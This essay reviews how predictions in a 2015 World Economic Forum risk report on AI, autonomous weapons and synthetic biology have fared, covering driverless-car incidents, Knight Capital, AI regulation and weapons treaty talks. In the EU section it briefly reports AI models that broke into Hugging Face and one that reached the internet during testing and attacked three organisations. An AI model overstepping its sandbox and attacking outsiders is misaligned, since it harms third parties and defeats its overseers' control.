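On 11 November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua reports that the state called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries.

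The good crash record is consistent with the ban, because a crash rate averages over millions of miles, very few of which involve closed freeways. A fleet's mistakes also differ from those of human drivers, because all of Waymo's cars run much the same software. If one car misreads a barrier, others can make the same mistake at the same spot until somebody steps in.

### Who answers for a crash

The actual disputes over self-driving cars have had little to do with the choice between passengers and pedestrians that worried Petermeier and Russell. A car that detects danger early enough to choose between victims can usually brake in time to avoid harming either. The serious failures have come from cars that misinterpreted what was in front of them.

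The best-known self-driving car death involved failures by the software and the safety driver, not a choice between one life and another. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not programmed the software to expect people on foot away from a crossing. The safety driver was looking at a phone.

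Uber settled privately with Herzberg's family within two weeks. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case gives little guidance on who would be criminally responsible for a crash involving a Waymo, which has no safety driver.

Some legislatures have done better. Under a 2018 British act, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then pursue the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove why the software did what it did, which an ordinary person could least afford to do. A 2021 German law addresses the moral choice directly. It requires an autonomous car to put human life above property and animals, and if the car cannot avoid endangering someone, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics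 such as age. The law does not specify whether being inside the car counts as a personal characteristic, so it leaves the box's exact question partly open.

### Knight Capital

The box's example of programs acting too fast for people is a trading event that nearly bankrupted Knight Capital, an American stockbroker. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulated the firm, explains what happened in detail in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

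Knight used a program that split each customer order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. In late July 2012 the firm installed new code for it on eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 engineers had moved the code that counted completed trades, so Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete, and they did not retest Power Peg after the change.

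A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On the morning of 1 August, customers' orders reached that server with the switch on. Power Peg started up and traded continuously.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake. Getting out of these positions cost it over $460 million.

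The box makes a small error in dating the event to May 2012. Its own footnote cites a Reuters report of 1 August, which is also the date the SEC's order gives for the event.

The choice of example is a more serious fault, because Knight's program did not learn or pursue a goal in any interesting sense. It exactly followed old instructions that a botched software release had switched on. If every automatic trading program counts as AI, the term covers most of the software in finance, and the warning is no longer about AI in particular.

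Knight's staff had some time to notice the problem. From 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the unwanted positions growing once trading began, but Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. The technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

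The point about speed still holds. The SEC concluded that fast automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event, and that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the one at Knight Capital. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement and called it the first case under its market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls against erroneous orders.

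A system that learns would be harder to protect in this way, because there may be no faulty line of code for a second technician to find. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee addressed this problem in its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* report on AI. It warned that trading models might all respond to a shock in the same way at the same time and so make it worse, and that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. The second warning applies the box's argument about misdirected goals to finance and would have made a better example than Knight, although it describes a possible event rather than an actual loss.

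### Harms that the box left out

Petermeier and Russell wrote mostly about machines that do things nobody wanted, but much of the harm in 2026 came from people whose machines worked as they intended. The word "misuse" in the Forum's survey describes these cases rather well.

AI now generates synthetic media, meaning pictures, sound and video, on a large scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days around the start of 2026. The evidence on disinformation is more mixed. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot covertly argued against people's opinions on an economic policy for eight weeks. This moved their opinions by about 1 percentage point, while a single, openly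 persuasive conversation moved them by 21 points.

The box does not connect AI with cyberattacks. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before rather than new in kind, and thought good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

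The box mentions Siri only as a sign of progress. More than a billion people now use AI, many of them by asking chatbots questions, and at that scale ordinary mistakes matter. Before the American elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on where, when and how to vote. NPR reported that 14% of the chatbots' answers in October were wrong or out of date.

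## What laws and treaties have done about the gaps the report named

### Why new technologies are hard to govern

In 2015 few laws dealt with synthetic images, chatbots or AI agents. The World Economic Forum expected the law to lag and gave several reasons in chapter 2.4. It described governance gaps, which are technologies or uses that no existing rule or regulator clearly covers.

Existing rules were patchy because regulators had written them for particular machines. They had long regulated airliner autopilots tightly but had no satisfactory policy for drones, which also fly themselves. Rules for small commercial drones took effect in the United States in 2016 and in the European Union at the end of 2020. A different gap remains because, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why cybersecurity and physical autonomous AI must be governed together* (2026), the systems that manage airspace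 were not designed for large numbers of autonomous aircraft flying at once.

It is also unclear who should make the rules. Harm can cross borders, but an international rule has little force until each country writes it into its own law, and countries want different rules. For instance, Americans accept genetically modified food more readily than Europeans do. Within one country, several regulators may have grounds to oversee the same invention, or none may want to. A driverless car is a vehicle, a computer and a device on a network, and there is often no procedure for deciding which regulator is responsible.

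Regulators also have to balance precaution against innovation, which is difficult because testing a new organism may itself let it escape. The Forum thought that if regulators held back, religious movements and campaign groups might stifle the work, or companies might write their own rules to keep others out. Public feeling complicates regulation because it does not follow the size of the danger. Almost every country forbids human cloning, while Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal that keeps people with dementia company, wins sympathy so easily that people may forget to ask whether it is safe.

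### The timing dilemma

The Forum's argument depends most on timing. A government that regulates a technology early has to guess what it will become. If the government waits until the effects are clear, companies will have invested, customers will have built habits around the product, and change will be expensive. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980, though the Forum did not cite him. A city in 1900, for example, could easily have kept cars out, but nobody there could have foreseen smog and commuter suburbs. By 1960 both were well known, but millions of people depended on their cars.

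Heavy rules at an early stage may stop a technology from developing before anyone finds out what it is good for, while a hands-off approach may allow damage that no later law can undo. A parliament can repeal a bad law, but nobody can recall a gene that is spreading through wild mosquitoes or an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. This favours regulating early where the harm would be irreversible and waiting where it would not. Waiting also has a drawback for the industry it is supposed to help. The World Economic Forum pointed out in its 2017 edition that investors hesitate to back a technology that governments may later ban or the public may shun.

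The Forum suggested different oversight for research, development and use, so that governments would not have to settle everything at once. It also argued that "it is never too early to start discussions", even long before anyone knows what rules to write, because international agreement had taken 60 years for biological weapons and 80 for chemical weapons. This is a modest and sensible conclusion, since discussions take few resources.

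Global Risks 2015 therefore recommended flexible rules, which regulators would revise as evidence came in, and early dialogue among regulators, scientists, companies and the public. Maynard agreed that everyone should be involved but also asked for much more research funding. The Forum also wanted the rules to be predictable enough for investors, which conflicts with flexibility because every revision makes a rule less predictable. Dialogue helps people who lack information or do not trust one another, but it helps much less when a government understands a proposal and does not want it.

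### Rules for AI in Europe

The World Economic Forum (2016) found demand for AI rules in its survey on emerging technologies. The EU's AI Act, the broadest law so far, came into force almost eight years later, in August 2024. Its duties for companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining companies up to 3% of their yearly turnover. The Commission's president, von der Leyen, sat on the 2015 report's advisory board.

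The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, but the draft had no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as screening job applicants, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Legislators added the missing rules during the negotiations, mostly after they had seen ChatGPT. The EU had guessed wrong about what it would need to regulate, but because it had started early, legislators already had a bill to correct.

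The Commission may soon use its new powers for the first time. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October, which *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes as the first test of enforcement. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission says only that it is still assessing the replies.

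The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the two incidents, since both happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. If the Act does not cover the incidents, it leaves an odd gap, because they harmed outsiders at the research stage, and the Forum wanted oversight of research as well as use.

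### Rules for AI elsewhere

American states have done more than the federal government. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required safety precautions before a company trained a very large model. A year later he signed a less strict law, in force since January 2026, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure, so the public can see what a company has promised, but the company decides how much to promise.

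In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan for a ten-year halt to state regulation of AI, but in December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of his policy argue that fifty sets of rules would hold companies back. That is a fair objection to state laws, but it is weaker when there is no federal law to replace them, and Congress had passed no general law on AI by the end of 2025.

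International agreements are weaker still. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature. The treaty excludes national defence and lets each government choose how to apply its duties to private companies, which build nearly all the leading models. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting for governments to discuss AI. Both are close to the dialogue the Forum recommended, but neither has binding powers.

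These rules came late for the chatbots now in use. The Commission could not fine ChatGPT's maker until three years and eight months after the chatbot's release. But the rules are early for the smarter-than-human AI that worried Petermeier and Russell most, and the EU at least has officials with the legal power to inspect a model. The usefulness of that power will depend on how quickly they can act. In the Hugging Face case, the only result so far, after five months, is a request for information.

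### Weapons that choose their own targets

Attacks on civilians are unlawful whatever weapon an army uses, but Petermeier and Russell were unsure who would be responsible for one if a machine picked the target. A war crime normally requires intent, which a machine does not have, and perhaps neither the programmer nor the commander foresaw that particular attack. In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs, agreed as a guiding principle that accountability cannot pass to machines. The principle is not binding and does not specify which person should be charged.

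The AI box also raised the question of whether human control happens before a weapon's launch or during its flight. Drones have made this a practical question. An operator may mark a tank on a screen and leave the drone to follow it after jamming cuts the radio link. Another may send a drone to an area with instructions to attack any tank it recognises. Both operators made a decision, but only the first chose the specific target.

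Accounts of how far such weapons have spread differ partly because people draw this line in different places. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, describes growing deployment, mainly of drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few places but not widely deployed. The narrower account is more convincing, since activists who want a ban have no reason to play down the weapons' spread, and human pilots still steer many of the drones in these wars. In one of the earliest reports, a UN panel said that drones capable of attacking without a link to an operator had hunted retreating soldiers in Libya in 2020, but it did not establish that the drones chose their own targets.

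### Twelve years of talks

Governments began discussing lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014, which was consistent with the Forum's advice to start early. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement. By September 2025, 42 countries thought the draft good enough to negotiate from, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That same month nearly 130 countries agreed a text defining the weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls a first step towards talks on a treaty.

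Support was wider outside the convention. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states, about five in every six UN members, backed a General Assembly resolution in October 2026. A similar resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions; Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. Assembly resolutions pass by majority vote but are not binding. Any of the convention's 128 members can block the binding rules it could produce, because it decides by consensus.

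The review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was the obvious time to begin negotiating a treaty. Fifty states, including France, Germany and Brazil, had asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft treaty by the end of that year. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and that the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

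Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed on the last night of talks. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the account is detailed enough to be useful. Under the draft at about two on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. An hour later, the delegates settled on a text under which experts will report back in 2028. The rules they propose may be binding or optional.

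Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement but admitted that others might judge it less favorably. Their case is stronger, because the new mandate commits governments to little beyond further meetings, whereas a mandate to negotiate would have committed them to negotiating a treaty. Russia and the United States can also each still veto the result.

Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had, like Russia, resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing *The Guardian*, reports that the American position is largely that each state should impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law. ABC News describes Russia and the United States as wanting more freedom to develop the weapons, and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous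 Warfare Command in October.

A better reason to doubt a ban is that it would be hard to verify. A remotely controlled drone and one that picks its own targets can be the same aircraft with different software, so an inspector could not tell them apart by looking. National controls do not solve this problem either, and they leave each government to judge its own conduct.

### Landmines, gas and germs as precedents

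The Forum thought near-unanimous public support for a ban would probably be fairly easy to get, as with landmines. Opinion leans that way but is far from unanimous. In an Ipsos poll across 28 countries around the end of 2020, about three in five people opposed the use of such weapons and about one in five supported it.

Landmines are a useful comparison because public support for a ban did not win over the great powers. Talks under the same convention failed to produce a ban in 1996, so willing governments negotiated a treaty elsewhere, where no country had a veto, and signed it in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia moved to leave the treaty. Løvold wants supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons to look outside the convention too. They could probably get one that way, but it would mostly bind countries that are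 not the leading makers of these weapons.

The Forum's figures of 60 and 80 years came from its interview with Russell. They hold up if the count starts with the First World War and ends with a full ban on possession:

| Weapon | Early use in the First World War | Ban on use | Ban on possession signed | In force | Years from use to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 1915 | 1925 | 1972 | 1975 | 60 |
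| Chemical | 1915 | 1925 | 1993 | 1997 | 82 |

How long a weapons ban seems to take depends on the start and end points chosen. States agreed in 1925, only ten years after the first big gas attacks, not to use chemical or biological weapons, although many reserved the right to retaliate. Members of the convention on conventional weapons have also sometimes moved faster than they have on autonomous weapons. They banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had fielded them. Speed seems to depend less on when talks begin than on how much the major powers want the weapon, and they want autonomous drones far more than they wanted blinding lasers.

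### Synthetic biology and gene drives

In his box on synthetic biology, Sandberg imagined a lone person making a virus as deadly as Ebola and as contagious as flu. No such case is known. The World Economic Forum's *At biosecurity's frontier, risks and resilience are on the rise* (2026) says that a skilled individual could "in principle" design a harmful organism, but rates natural outbreaks as more likely.

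Sandberg identified a gap in the rules, which were designed for universities and companies, not amateurs. In 2013 a crowdfunding project promised 600,000 seeds of glowing plants without any regulator's oversight. Screening DNA orders could close the gap, because amateurs have to buy DNA too. But the 2024 American screening framework applied to researchers with federal funding, which amateurs rarely have. Trump ordered the framework's revision in May 2025, and the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025. AI companies have also added safeguards. Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help a novice make a biological weapon.

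In a box on gene drives, Florin expected engineered ones within a few years. Researchers reported them in fruit flies and mosquitoes by the end of 2015, and in 2018 a team at Imperial College London used one to wipe out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within eleven generations. Nobody had released one into the wild by the end of 2025. In August of that year, Burkina Faso halted even a project that released modified mosquitoes without gene drives.

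Discussion of gene drives came before their use. In 2018 the members of the UN's biodiversity convention called for a risk assessment of each proposed release. In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and campaign groups, narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species and chose to judge cases one by one. Florin's complaint that control lists cover only infectious agents still largely applies. DNA suppliers check orders mainly for sequences from dangerous germs and toxins, so the parts of a mosquito gene drive would normally pass.
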